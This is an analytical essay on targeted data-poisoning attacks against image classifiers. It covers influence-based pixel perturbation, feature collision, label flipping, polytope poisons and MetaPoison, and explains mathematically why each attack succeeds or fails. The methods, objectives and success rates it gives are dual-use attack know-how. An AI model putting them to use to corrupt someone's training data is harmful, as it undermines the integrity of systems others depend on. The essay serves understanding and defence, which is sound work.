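If the training photographs hardly extend along a direction, a typical target of the same kind will hardly extend along it either. Its component along a direction is typically proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so it would be ten times smaller in the weak direction, and the advantage would shrink from 100 to 10. The full factor of 100 applies to targets that are unusual in exactly that direction.

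One altered photograph in 1,800 can matter when the eigenvalue along the chosen direction is small. A target fish that the classifier gets right with 90% confidence has a score of 2.2, which the attacker has to reduce to zero. If the altered photograph has a doubt of 0.23, the product of the target's component and the displacement along that direction must reach about 4,300 for an eigenvalue of 0.25, but only 43 for an eigenvalue of 0.0025.

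The smallest eigenvalue depends on the penalty. A copy of Koh and Liang's code on notebook.community, a site that republishes programming notebooks, sets the strength of the penalty to 0.001, which under the usual convention adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue. The training data can contribute to at most 1,800 directions, one for each photograph. In at least 248 of the 2,048 directions, then, the penalty is the only thing holding the head in place. There the product has to reach only 17. (All of these figures come from a rule for small changes, so the proportions between them are more reliable than the figures themselves.)

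Confidence affects the result in two opposite ways. A photograph with 77% confidence has u = 0.23 and one with 90% has u = 0.10, so displacing the less certain photograph by the same amount has 2.3 times the effect. At 99% confidence, the effect would be 23 times smaller than at 77%. But the Hessian also contains the factors uᵢ(1−uᵢ). When the model is confident about nearly every training photograph, as it is here, the eigenvalues are small, which makes it easier to move the head by changing a photograph the model is unsure about.

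### A prediction as a sum over training images

Another way to see how a training photograph affects a prediction doesn't need an approximation. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from the same condition, that the loss has no slope at the end of training. If the training loss includes a penalty λ‖w‖², the condition for a two-class head is

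−(1/n) Σ uᵢ·yᵢ·hᵢ + 2λw = 0

Solving for w shows that the head is a weighted sum of the training representations:

w = Σ αᵢ·hᵢ, with αᵢ = uᵢ·yᵢ / (2λn)

The score of a target is the sum of αᵢ(hᵢ · hₜ) over all the training photographs, where hᵢ and hₜ are the representations of the photograph and the target. The weight αᵢ is larger in magnitude when the model assigns a lower probability to the photograph's label. Fish photographs raise the score of a target that resembles them, and dog photographs lower it. Yeh and colleagues tested this decomposition on VGG-16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10 images, and the outputs reconstructed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual outputs.

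If photograph i moves by d and all the weights αᵢ stay the same, the target's score changes by αᵢ(d · hₜ). The u·y·d term of the influence formula gives exactly this change in a direction where the training data do not extend at all, because the Hessian's eigenvalue there is 2λ. In a direction where other photographs do extend, the displacement also changes their scores. Their doubts and weights then adjust and cancel most of the effect, and H⁻¹ accounts for this cancellation.

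The inverse Hessian also lets an attack single out one target. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) point out in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* that ranking training images by αᵢ(hᵢ · hₜ) gives nearly the same list for every test image that the model puts in the same class. Photographs of one class have similar representations, so the differences between them barely affect the inner products. When Sui and colleagues rederived the weights with an inverse Hessian, different test images got different lists. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for one fish image but not for the other 299 or so needs those small differences, and the inverse Hessian magnifies them. Sui and colleagues also object that the original ranking changes with the choice of λ, which is hard to justify if the ranking is supposed to explain a network trained without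 that penalty.

Ordinary datasets already contain images that act somewhat like poison. Yeh and colleagues studied a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. Four training images were among those that most strongly lowered the antelope score for each of the 12. Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal.

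The representer sum concerns the target's score, whereas Koh and Liang's influence concerns its loss, which adds a factor uₜ, the model's uncertainty about the target. This factor is almost zero when the model classifies the target correctly with near-certainty. Yeh and colleagues found that for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the computed influence of every training image was exactly zero. The sign of a tiny influence can still guide an attack, unless the computer rounds the influence to zero.

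### The attack on the dog-versus-fish classifier

Koh and Liang turned the perturbation influence into an attack that alters a training photograph in steps. Each step computes the influence of every pixel value on the target's loss, then raises the value by 0.02 if its influence is positive and lowers it by 0.02 if negative. Using only the signs makes all 268,203 contributions add up, as in the example of aligned changes to a single entry of the representation. The attack then moves any out-of-range values back into their allowed range, retrains the head, and repeats the procedure 100 times. Although only the head is trained, computing the influence requires differentiating through the entire network.

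Every altered pixel value has to round to the same grey level as the original, so the altered photograph looks the same on a screen, but saving it as an ordinary image file erases the change. An attacker could not deliver this poison by putting doctored pictures online and would need access to the images after the software has converted them to decimal numbers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the classifier is than of how a real attack would happen.

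Koh and Liang treated each of the 591 test photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly as a separate target, with its own altered copy of the 1,800 training photographs. Altering one training photograph per target flipped 335 of the 591 predictions, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten, or 0.6% of the training set, flipped all but one.

Changing a single training photograph could also flip several predictions at once. Koh and Liang took 30 pictures of Koh's dog in different poses and against different backgrounds, and searched for a change to one training photograph that would raise the average loss over all 30. An invisible change made the classifier label 16 of the dog pictures as fish.

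These attacks moved the representations by about a whole class radius but moved the pixels by less than 1% of one. This difference might let a defender detect the attacks.

Koh and Liang also found that the attack tends to move the photograph in a direction of low variance, which makes the model overfit in that direction. This follows from the Hessian. If the altered photograph is the only one that extends far along some direction, training can most easily reduce its loss by tilting w along that direction, because the scores of the other training photographs hardly change. The score of a target that extends along the same direction does change, and nothing in the training data corrects it. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples, though they did not test this. The formula supports this expectation because the factor 1/n shrinks and the additional photographs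 constrain directions that were weakly constrained before.

They also observe that ambiguous or mislabelled photographs make the best poison. The training photograph that flipped the 16 pictures of Koh's dog shows both a dog and a fish. The model's confidence on it was 77%, the lowest for any training photograph, and the next lowest was 90%. A mislabelled photograph would be even more effective. If the model gave its label a probability of 5%, the doubt (one minus that probability) would be 0.95, about four times that of the ambiguous photograph.

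Koh and Liang acknowledge that the head's side of this attack is mathematically equivalent to earlier gradient-based poisoning attacks on simpler models, including one that Biggio and colleagues used in 2012 against a linear classifier of handwritten digits. That attack had to change the digits obviously to work, because in a linear classifier on raw pixels the representation is the image itself, so the amplification is 1 and a large displacement is always visible. Koh and Liang added the step of sending the gradient back through a deep feature extractor, where a tiny change in the pixels can cause a large displacement.

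### Why the attack retrains at every step

The small-δ formula holds the Jacobian, the doubt and the Hessian at their pre-attack values. A displacement of about one class radius isn't small and can change all three, even if the pixel change that causes it is invisible.

The Jacobian changes as ReLUs switch on and off, which is why Sabour and colleagues' linear approximation of φ did not come close to their guide images. The doubt u changes too. Suppose the model classifies a photograph of a dog correctly with 99% confidence, so that u is 0.01, and the displacement moves it exactly onto the decision plane. Its true doubt is now 0.5. The first-order rule adds u(1−u) times the change in score, 4.6, to the original doubt and gives about 0.055. It therefore underestimates the moved photograph's pull on the head by a factor of nine.

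A formula that uses the old Hessian also makes the opposite error, predicting too large a tilt of the head. Suppose that the photograph moves 10 units along a direction where the eigenvalue was only 0.001. The photograph itself now constrains that direction. With a doubt of 0.5, it adds 0.25 × 100/1,800, or about 0.014, to the eigenvalue, which makes the head about 15 times harder to move along it. The head tilts only until it fits the moved photograph reasonably well, but the old Hessian doesn't include the added constraint.

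Retraining after every step limits these errors. Each step starts from the current photograph and head, with a new Jacobian, residuals and Hessian, so the estimate only has to give the right sign for one more small change. The 0.02 step may not be small, though. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 it is about five grey levels, so a single step can push a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Repeated retraining is fast because the head is a logistic regression with 2,048 weights. The 57%, 77% and near-100% success rates come from heads retrained on the altered photographs, so they don't depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates.

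Retraining a whole network 100 times for each target would take far more computation. Rosser and colleagues instead computed v once, from a snapshot of a small residual network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and kept it fixed while they altered 100 training images in 50 steps. They then retrained every layer for a single pass through the data. They tested 200 images with each of the ten classes as the target, and the probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 cases. The target class was the network's top answer in 37% of cases, up from 10% before the training images were altered. The initial 10% is automatic, since one of the ten classes is always the network's existing answer. In the other 1,800 cases, the top answer changed to the target class 547 times, or 30%.

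Two comparisons show that the attack's success depended on the influence estimate. Random noise with the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the changes mattered. Altering 100 randomly chosen training images, instead of the 100 the influence function picked, gave much weaker results. The attack had less success against confident models. In a small language model that had learned to encrypt text by shifting letters, the attack made the wrong shift more probable, but the model still strongly preferred the right one. The effect also faded as the network trained for longer on the altered data, a weakness that *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a paper on altering the training data of language models, also notes.

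## Does representation sensitivity explain the attacks on frozen features?

The obvious explanation for Koh and Liang's results is that φ is very sensitive. This must be partly true, because a photograph affects a head on frozen features only through its representation, so the attacks must have changed the representations.

It is harder to say how much of the attacks' success comes from the displacement and how much from a head with more weights than training photographs. If sensitivity were the whole explanation, a large displacement would be enough to change a prediction, and an attacker who couldn't move a representation would fail. Several later experiments bear on these two implications, although most were designed for another purpose.

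### Feature collision

The attack of Shafahi and colleagues relies on displacement even more directly than Koh and Liang's. The attacker picks a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base b, a photograph from the class they want the model to predict, such as a dog. They then search for an image p that minimises

‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term pulls the representation of p towards the target's, and the second keeps p's pixels close to those of the base photograph. The result is a feature collision, an image that looks like a dog but has almost the same representation as the fish.

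The search alternates between changing the pixels to bring the representation closer to the target's and moving the image part of the way back towards the base. Shafahi and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds and stopped early if the two representations came within 3 units, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training photographs. The attacker then adds p to the training set with the label "dog", which is what a person would call it. This attack requires knowing φ but not the training photographs, whereas Koh and Liang's attacker needs the training set to compute influences and retrain the head.

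*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) gives the condition for success. The scores of the target and the poison differ by

s(t) − s(p) = w · (φ(t) − φ(p))

and the right-hand side can't be larger than ‖w‖ times the distance between the two representations. The poison's margin is its distance from the decision plane, |s(p)|/‖w‖. If the poison lies closer to the target than to the plane, both must fall on the same side. So once training has put the poison on the dog side with enough margin, the fish goes with it.

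Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog-versus-fish classifier by adding one poisoned image to the 1,800 training photographs and retraining the head from random weights. They did this 1,099 times, each with a different test photograph as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The classifier's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, or about two photographs, and never by more than 0.4.

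This is good evidence that Inception's φ is sensitive. The mean squared distance between a random dog and a random fish is the squared distance between the class centroids plus the mean squared spread of each class. A typical dog and a typical fish would therefore be about 1.4 class radii apart even if the centroids coincided, and they are farther apart than that because the classes are well separated. The poison has to cover most of that distance. In a second version of the attack, Shafahi and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 2 grey levels out of 255 instead of penalizing pixel changes, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

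They also measured the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned heads, which is how far the decision plane turned. It averaged 23 degrees, and most of the turn happened in the first pass through the data. At that angle, the new weight vector's sideways component is 42% as long as its component along the old one. In two dimensions, a turn like that would usually misclassify many points. Here the poisoned head misclassified about two more photographs than the clean one, which makes sense only if most photographs hardly extend along the sideways direction. The head has tilted along a low-variance direction, as Koh and Liang described.

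The poison may not account for all 23 degrees. Training started from random weights, and 1,801 photographs leave at least 247 of the 2,048 directions without data. Two clean heads trained from different random weights would therefore also differ by some angle, and that angle would be the right baseline for the 23 degrees.

### Why 100% and 57% aren't comparable

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with the 57% that Koh and Liang achieved by altering one photograph. Both used the same network and task, but the experiments differed in several other ways, most of which made Shafahi and colleagues' attack easier.

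Koh and Liang altered a photograph already in the training set, which limited them to its 1,800 images. Shafahi and colleagues added a new image whose base came from the test set. Koh and Liang attacked only the test photographs that the clean classifier got right, whereas Shafahi and colleagues removed duplicates of training images and targeted every remaining test photograph. Their clean classifier's accuracy was 99.5%, so it probably misclassified about five of those targets before the attack.

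Shafahi and colleagues write that they limited pixel changes to 2 grey levels to match Koh and Liang, but Koh and Liang's limit was half a level. The later attack could therefore change each pixel about four times as much and, to first order, move the representation about four times as far.

The two heads probably also fitted their training data to different degrees. Shafahi and colleagues report a training loss below 0.00001 in all their experiments. If that is the average over 1,801 examples, no example can have a confidence below about 98%. Koh and Liang's classifier fitted at least one example less closely, with only 77% confidence on its most ambiguous training photograph. A head that fits its training data more tightly gives the poison a larger margin, and that margin carries the target across the plane.

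The 100% success rate therefore doesn't show that feature collision makes better use of a single image than an influence-based attack does. Koh and Liang flipped all but one of their targets by altering ten photographs, so a few more poisoned images nearly close the gap.

### How the other photographs hold the head in place

Shafahi and colleagues don't credit sensitivity alone for their 100% success rate. They write that this rate isn't generally possible when retraining only the head, and that they achieved it because the head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. The fit matters because a collision only places the poison next to the target. Under the condition in the 2019 paper on transferable poisons, the attack fails unless training also puts the poison on the wrong side of the plane.

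A small example shows how other photographs can prevent this. Suppose a fish target has a score of +2, and the attacker has given a poisoned dog exactly the same representation. To fit the poison, the head must lower the score at that point to −2. Suppose it can do this only by changing its weight along one direction, in which the poison and the target both have a component of 2. Another m photographs have a component of 1 in that direction, and their scores already fit their labels.

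If the head changes its weight by a, the score of each of the m photographs moves by a in one direction or the other, and the poison misses its desired score by 2a + 4. With a squared-error loss, which is easier to solve than the logistic loss, the head minimises

m·a² + (2a + 4)²

The minimum is at a = −8/(m + 4), so the target's score changes by 2a = −16/(m + 4).

With no other photographs along the direction, the target's score falls by 4, to −2, and the head classifies the fish as a dog. With four, the score falls to 0, exactly on the decision boundary. With 36 it falls by only 0.4, and with 396 by 0.04. The poison's representation is in the same place in all four cases, but when many other photographs lie along the direction, the head can't fit the poison without spoiling their scores.

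More generally, if the poison extends d units along the direction and the squared extents of the other photographs add up to S, the poison gets a fraction d²/(S + d²) of the change it needs. Statisticians call this fraction the leverage of a training example. The leverages of all the examples sum to at most the number of weights. With 1,801 linearly independent representations, 2,048 weights and no penalty, every example has a leverage of 1, so the head can fit each one exactly. With 18,000 examples, the average leverage would be at most about 11%.

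Displacement still helps the attacker, because d is squared in the formula. If the poison and the target extended 20 units along the direction instead of 2, the poison would get about half of the change it needs even with 396 other photographs. How far a representation must move depends on how much data lies along the direction it moves in, so a displacement of one class radius can be more than enough in one dataset and harmless in another. The formula also explains why Shafahi and colleagues advise attackers to choose outliers as targets. A collision puts the poison where the target is, and few other photographs constrain the head near an outlier.

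Their experiment with three classes complicates their explanation. They added 900 cats, bringing the total to 2,700 clean photographs, and the attack still succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets, with a clean accuracy of 96.4%. They argue that the head still had more weights than examples, because it had 2,048 for each class, or 6,144 in total. But a third class also adds requirements. Fixing a photograph's three scores relative to each other takes two equations, so the 2,701 photographs require 5,402. Adding the same vector to all three sets of weights never changes a prediction, so only 4,096 of the weights can help to satisfy these equations. That is too few to fit every possible set of relative scores.

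The head classified every training photograph correctly, which only required the correct class to have the highest score. Having more weights than examples guarantees that the head can fit the poison, but an attack can succeed without that guarantee. Its success depends on how much data lies along the direction the attacker uses, and comparing the number of weights with the number of examples gives only a rough estimate of that.

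### Separation, spread and reach

The most systematic study of when linear classifiers resist poisoning covers indiscriminate attacks, not targeted ones. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best known attacks on several standard datasets, adding poison equal to 3% of the training data. The attacks performed about equally well on any one dataset, but their effect varied widely between datasets.

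To explain this, Suya and colleagues project all the data onto the weight vector w of the clean classifier and compute three quantities. The separation is the distance between the two class means along w. The spread is the standard deviation within the classes. The projected constraint size is the range along w that the permitted poison points can cover. The table gives their results for a linear support vector machine, which differs from logistic regression mainly in its loss.

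| Dataset | Rise in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam emails | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Part of the reason is a short argument about the loss. The poisoned head minimises the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the poison, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Its total therefore can't be higher than the total the clean head would have had on the same data. The poison's loss is never negative, and the loss they use is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so

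error of poisoned head ≤ clean loss of clean head + ε × ℓ(reach)

where ℓ(reach) limits the loss that the clean head can have on any permitted poison point. Well-separated classes with little spread make the first term small. A short reach makes the second term small.

Sensitivity would enter this bound through the reach. If the attacker may only make invisible changes to photographs, the permitted points are the representations those changes can produce. A more sensitive φ produces a wider range of them, but that range has limits. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) studies attackers who identify the most damaging representations and then search for images that produce them. No existing attack could exactly reproduce the desired representations with a limited number of normal-looking images.

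Suya and colleagues varied only the reach in one experiment. They trained a classifier directly on the pixels of handwritten 1s and 7s and let poisoned pixel values go up to c times the normal maximum. The poisoned images aren't valid when c is above 1, but the clean data, and therefore the separation and spread, stay the same. Error rose by 2.4 points at c = 1, 4.9 at c = 3, 7.8 at c = 5 and 15.6 at c = 10. On this evidence, letting poison move farther makes it more harmful even when the rest of the task is fixed. Suya and colleagues caution that their wider results, across datasets, show correlation, not causation.

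They also trained linear classifiers on representations of trucks and ships from different feature extractors: a small older network, LeNet, and a ResNet-18 at successive stages of its training. The better the extractor, the less damage the poison did, with a correlation of −0.98 between the rise in error and each of the two ratios in the table. But they allowed poisoned representations anywhere between the smallest and largest clean values of each entry, regardless of whether any image could produce them. Two extractors with the same clean representations would therefore allow the same poisoned ones, even if one amplified pixel changes a hundredfold and the other barely amplified them. So the experiment shows that the layout of the classes matters, but not whether input sensitivity does.

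The bound limits the error on the data the head trains on, and carries over to new photographs only if training and test errors are about the same, which they aren't for the dog-versus-fish classifier. When Suya and colleagues added poison equal to 0.1% of the training set, which is one or two points, the training error rose from 0.1% to 0.8% but the test error rose from 0.8% to 9.5%. They attribute this to the small number of photographs and the high dimension of the representations, and warn that an attacker who can see the test set can overfit to it. A targeted attacker is in that position because they choose the test photograph before they make the poison.

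### Flipping labels on the same features

If displacing representations were the only way to control this head with a few examples, an attack that left every representation unchanged would need many poisoned examples. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) tried such an attack on the dog-versus-fish data, using frozen Inception features as Koh and Liang had. For each of the 600 test photographs, they flipped the labels of the most influential training photographs one at a time, recomputing the influences as they went, and recorded how many flips it took to change the prediction.

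With one label flip per target, 93.7% of the test photographs were still classified correctly, but this fell to 29.3% with ten flips and 0.5% with 25. More than 99% of the predictions changed after at most 23 flips, which is 1.3% of the training labels. An attacker who controls labels can therefore change a chosen prediction with a small amount of poison and without moving any representation, so the attack doesn't require representation sensitivity.

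Converted to the same measure, Koh and Liang's figures show that 43% of the 600 photographs were still classified correctly after the attacker altered one training photograph, and 0.2% after the attacker altered ten. An invisible change to one photograph therefore changed over half of the predictions, while flipping one label changed about 5%. Some of this gap may be due to a weaker search for labels to flip, since Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attack straightforward and expect others to improve on it. The heads may also have had different penalties. But a difference this large on the same kind of features suggests that an attacker can change many more predictions by choosing where a representation goes than by changing its label.

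The influence formula helps to explain this. Flipping the label of a photograph with representation h changes its gradient by exactly y·h, however confident the model was about it, so the target's score changes by about

−(1/n) y (hₜ · H⁻¹h)

where hₜ is the target's representation. The displacement term in the formula for altered pixels has u·y·d instead, where u is the model's doubt about the photograph and d the displacement. Since u is usually small at first, a label flip seems to have the advantage. But the label-flipper has to use the 1,800 directions that the photographs already provide, whereas the attacker who alters pixels can push d towards the direction H⁻¹hₜ, which affects this particular target most. Retraining after each step also raises u as the photograph moves to the wrong side of the plane.

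Feature collision combines both advantages. A poisoned dog with the fish's representation has almost the same effect on the head as the fish itself would have if the attacker could add it with the label "dog". The first-order change in the target's score is then

−(1/n)(1 − uₜ) yₜ (hₜ · H⁻¹hₜ)

where uₜ is the model's doubt about the target, which is close to zero for a correctly classified photograph. The factor 1 − uₜ is therefore close to 1, and the direction is the target's own.

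Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that changing an image until its features no longer match its label is theoretically equivalent to changing the label until it no longer matches the features. On frozen features, the damage comes from pairing a representation with the wrong label. Sensitivity lets an attacker create that pairing while the photograph and its label still look correct to a person, which is why the attack can be invisible and clean-label. Sensitivity also explains much of the power of a single image, but the head would be vulnerable to a few wrong pairings even if φ were perfectly stable.

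A classifier's vulnerability to label flipping depends on the dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked an undefended classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, trained on 13,007 images. With 100 labels flipped per target, or 0.8% of the labels, it still classified 91.6% of the test images correctly. On the dog and fish task, accuracy was only 29.3% after 0.6% of the labels were flipped. This contrast is consistent with the leverage argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having more data, because the tasks also differ in their networks and in how cleanly the classes separate.

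They also built a dog-versus-fish classifier that resists flipped labels. They could guarantee that 81.3% of its test predictions were correct and would stay the same under the 23 flips that defeated the undefended classifier. The new classifier used representations from a different network, reduced them to fewer dimensions, penalised large weights and in effect averaged over many random label changes. Because all of these changed at once, the result doesn't show which of them kept the head from changing.

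### Changing only the feature extractor

A direct test of the sensitivity explanation would change only φ and keep the photographs, labels and head the same. Attackers face a version of this test whenever they don't know which network the victim uses. According to the 2019 paper on transferable poisons, a small distance between poison and target under one feature extractor doesn't guarantee a small distance under another. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which proposes a later attack of the same family, states that the original collision attack fails when the attacker doesn't know φ.

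When a collision attack fails because the victim's network differs from the attacker's, the poison's pixels and labels are unchanged, but its representation is no longer close to the target's. The attack therefore needs the perturbation to move the representation toward the target's in the victim's own network. However, the victim's network may be just as sensitive as the attacker's, only to different perturbations, so the failure doesn't show that low sensitivity protects against the attack.

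Attackers have partly solved the problem by using several poisons that surround the target. If the target's representation is a weighted average of the poisons' representations, its score under a linear head is the same weighted average of their scores. Any linear head that classifies all the poisons as dogs must therefore classify the target as a dog. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks* uses an ensemble of networks to find poisons that surround the target in several representation spaces at once. *Bullseye Polytope* observes that the target tends to end up near the edge of the region between the poisons, where a small difference between networks can leave it outside. Its method raised the success rate by 7.44% on average when the victim retrained only the head.

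Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, come closer to testing the sensitivity explanation. They trained a network while continually generating poisons against it, so that it learned to classify its training images correctly despite them. They then kept this network as the base and retrained an ordinary last layer on poisoned data. The base withstood a Bullseye Polytope-type collision attack, as the explanation predicts. However, such training may also change how far apart the classes lie and how the representations spread out, and Suya and colleagues' results suggest that either change could protect a last layer by itself.

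To separate these effects, an experiment would need to vary the feature extractor and, independently, how strongly the training data constrain the head. The extractors could be an ordinary Inception network and several versions trained to resist small input changes to different degrees. The experimenter could vary the constraint on the head by training on 900, 3,000 or 10,000 photographs per class or by reducing the number of entries in the representation. For each combination, they would attack the same targets in two ways, once with the same limit on pixel changes and once by moving the representation itself by a fixed number of class radii, regardless of the pixels.

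If sensitivity drives the attacks, success at a fixed pixel limit should fall as the amplification falls, and the differences between extractors should mostly disappear when every representation moves equally far. If the small training set drives them, success should fall as the number of photographs grows, even when the displacement stays the same. Differences between extractors that remain at equal displacement would suggest that the layout of the classes matters. The experiment would also measure how the share of flipped predictions changes as the displacement grows from a tenth of a class radius to several. Koh and Liang's single figure of about one class radius isn't enough to establish this. Since φ stays frozen, each run only requires retraining a logistic regression, and most of the computation would go into training the extractors.

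## What changes when every layer is trained on the poisoned data?

When the victim retrains only the head, φ never changes, so an attacker can calculate exactly where each altered photograph's representation will be during training. In end-to-end training, the attacker can no longer do this, because φ changes after the attacker computes how far each representation is displaced. The poisoned photographs are also part of the data that φ learns from, so training can undo the displacement the attack depends on.

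### A poisoned frog returns to the frogs

Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen when they added one poisoned image to the training data of a scaled-down AlexNet and trained every layer for ten more passes. The network already classified all of its CIFAR-10 training images and 74.5% of the test images correctly. The target was an image of an airplane, and the poison was an image of a frog whose pixels they had altered until its representation nearly matched the airplane's.

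In a two-dimensional plot of the representations, the poisoned frog and the airplane overlapped before retraining. After retraining, the decision boundary had hardly moved, but the poisoned frog was back among the other frogs. The airplane was still among the other airplanes, and the attack had failed.

They explain that a collision exploits flaws in the filters of the early layers. Because the poisoned image carries the label "frog", training lowers its loss by correcting those flaws, which works against the collision. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist altered images by training on them with their correct labels.

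The plots support most of this account. Projecting points onto a plane can bring them closer together but can't push them apart, so the separation after retraining also exists in the full representation space. The boundary is almost unchanged, so φ must have changed. But the plots show only the penultimate layer, so they don't establish that the change happened in the early layers.

### Fifty poisons move the target

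To keep training from separating the poisons from the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target, an airplane, into each base image of a frog at 30% opacity before searching for a collision. They also used 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. A filter that responds to the faint airplane in the poisoned frogs will also respond to the real airplane, so the network can't easily separate the two.

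With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. This rate comes from 30 trials, so it's uncertain by about nine percentage points. In the attacks with airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when the blended copy was fainter.

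Shafahi and colleagues also removed one part of the attack at a time, using a single airplane image as the target. The attack failed when they removed either the blended copy of the target or the collision search. It also failed when they made all 50 poisons from one frog image, probably because the network then only had to learn to resist alterations to that image.

The boundary turned by only fractions of a degree even when the attack worked. Instead, the target's representation moved into the other class. To compare this with what happens on frozen features, write w and φ for the head and feature extractor before retraining, and w′ and φ′ for the same things afterwards. Leaving out the constant b, the target's score changes by exactly

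(w′ − w) · φ(t) + w′ · (φ′(t) − φ(t))

The first term comes from the change in the head and the second from the movement of the target's representation. With frozen features the second term is zero, so only the change in the head can alter the prediction. In the end-to-end experiment, the first term was small and the second flipped the prediction.

| | Frozen features (dogs and fish) | End-to-end training (CIFAR-10) |
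|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 1 | 50, each with a faint copy of the target |
| Training images | 1,801 | about 50,000 |
| Entries in the representation | 2,048 | 192 |
| Starting weights | random head | fully trained network |
| Turn of the boundary | 23 degrees on average | fractions of a degree |
| Target's representation | fixed | moves into the poisons' class |
| Success rate | 100% | about 60% (birds as dogs) |

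Shafahi and colleagues conclude that poisoning works by a fundamentally different mechanism in the two cases. The movement of the target supports this, but the difference between the angles is weaker evidence than it appears. A head with 192 weights per class fitted to 50,000 images can adjust little to a typical image, since the average leverage of an image is at most about 0.4%. It would probably have barely rotated even if φ had been frozen. The end-to-end runs also began from a trained network and used very small training steps, whereas the frozen-feature head started from random weights. The comparison lacks a control run that retrains only the head of the same AlexNet on the same 50,000 images.

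According to Zhao and colleagues, the effect of a feature-collision attack gradually wears off if the victim later retrains the network end to end on clean data. This makes sense because training on clean birds and dogs does nothing to keep the target bird among the dogs in feature space.

### Why collisions transfer poorly between feature extractors

End-to-end training from random weights gives each victim a different φ, even if the attacker knows the architecture and has the same training data. A collision made with one network then has to hold in another.

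A poison that collides with its target in one network often doesn't collide with it in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* attributes this partly to the collision objective. A collision requires every entry of the poison's representation to match the target's, which imposes hundreds or thousands of conditions on a single image. An attacker can look for an image that collides in several networks at once, but each network adds more conditions, and the search tends to meet them by leaving visible traces of the target on the poison. In one example, poisoned photographs of hooks showed a fish's tail.

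Surrounding the target with several poisons was meant to relax these conditions, since no single poison has to match the target and the weights in the average can differ between networks. The method also tolerates more error because the target can lie in a much larger region. If an attack still works when it misses by a distance ρ, a collision requires the target to lie within ρ of one of the poisons, while surrounding poisons allow it to lie within ρ of any point in the region between them.

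The 2019 experiments used five altered images of ships to make networks classify a frog as a ship. Only the head of each network was retrained, on 500 images, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the brightness range (about 25 grey levels). Collision attacks succeeded at most half of the time on each of the eight architectures, while poisons that surrounded the frog in feature space succeeded about half of the time or more on most of them.

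That advantage almost vanished when the victims trained every layer. Poisons that surrounded the target only in the penultimate layer had almost no success, and none against ResNet-50, even though the attacker had used other ResNet-50s to make them. This is probably because a whole network can learn to distinguish the poisoned ships from frogs in ways that a linear head can't. When the poisons surrounded the target in several layers at once, the success rate rose above 60% for all the architectures the attacker had used. GoogLeNet, which the attacker hadn't used, remained difficult to attack. These results suggest that targeting only the penultimate layer is ineffective when all the layers below it can change.

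### Poisoning without a collision

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) optimises the outcome of training directly instead of trying to place representations in particular locations. The attack simulates two steps of training on data that include the poisons, measures the target's loss with the attacker's chosen class as its label, and changes the poisons' pixels to reduce that loss. It averages over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poisons don't depend on one set of weights.

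In the simulations, two steps of training never caused the network to misclassify the target. In one example the attacker's loss, which has to be below zero for a misclassification, fell from about 9 to about 4 and then levelled off. Networks trained to the end on the same poisons did misclassify the target, because many small changes in the same direction had added up.

Huang and colleagues first repeated the fine-tuning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues as closely as they could. Their attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisons in 50,000 images and didn't need the blended copy of the target. They also plotted the penultimate-layer representations for a successful attack with five poisons. Before fine-tuning, the poisons were neither near the target nor among the other members of the target's class. Afterwards, the target had crossed the boundary into the poisons' class.

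Because a projection can't enlarge distances, this plot is good evidence that the poisons didn't collide with the target. But it covers only one successful attack and doesn't show how far a typical poison moved relative to the radius of its class.

The attack also worked on networks trained from random weights. Huang and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels, plus a slight colour shift. Success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across architectures and class pairs, and the rate was 72% when the attack aimed to make a small residual network classify birds as dogs. Feature collision had a 0% success rate in the same setting at every number of poisons tested.

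Plots of a successful attack with 50 poisons show the target's position during training. At the start, the network hasn't yet separated birds from dogs. As training proceeds, the two classes move apart, but the target bird drifts steadily from its own class towards the dogs. The poisons end up among the dogs, on the side closer to the birds.

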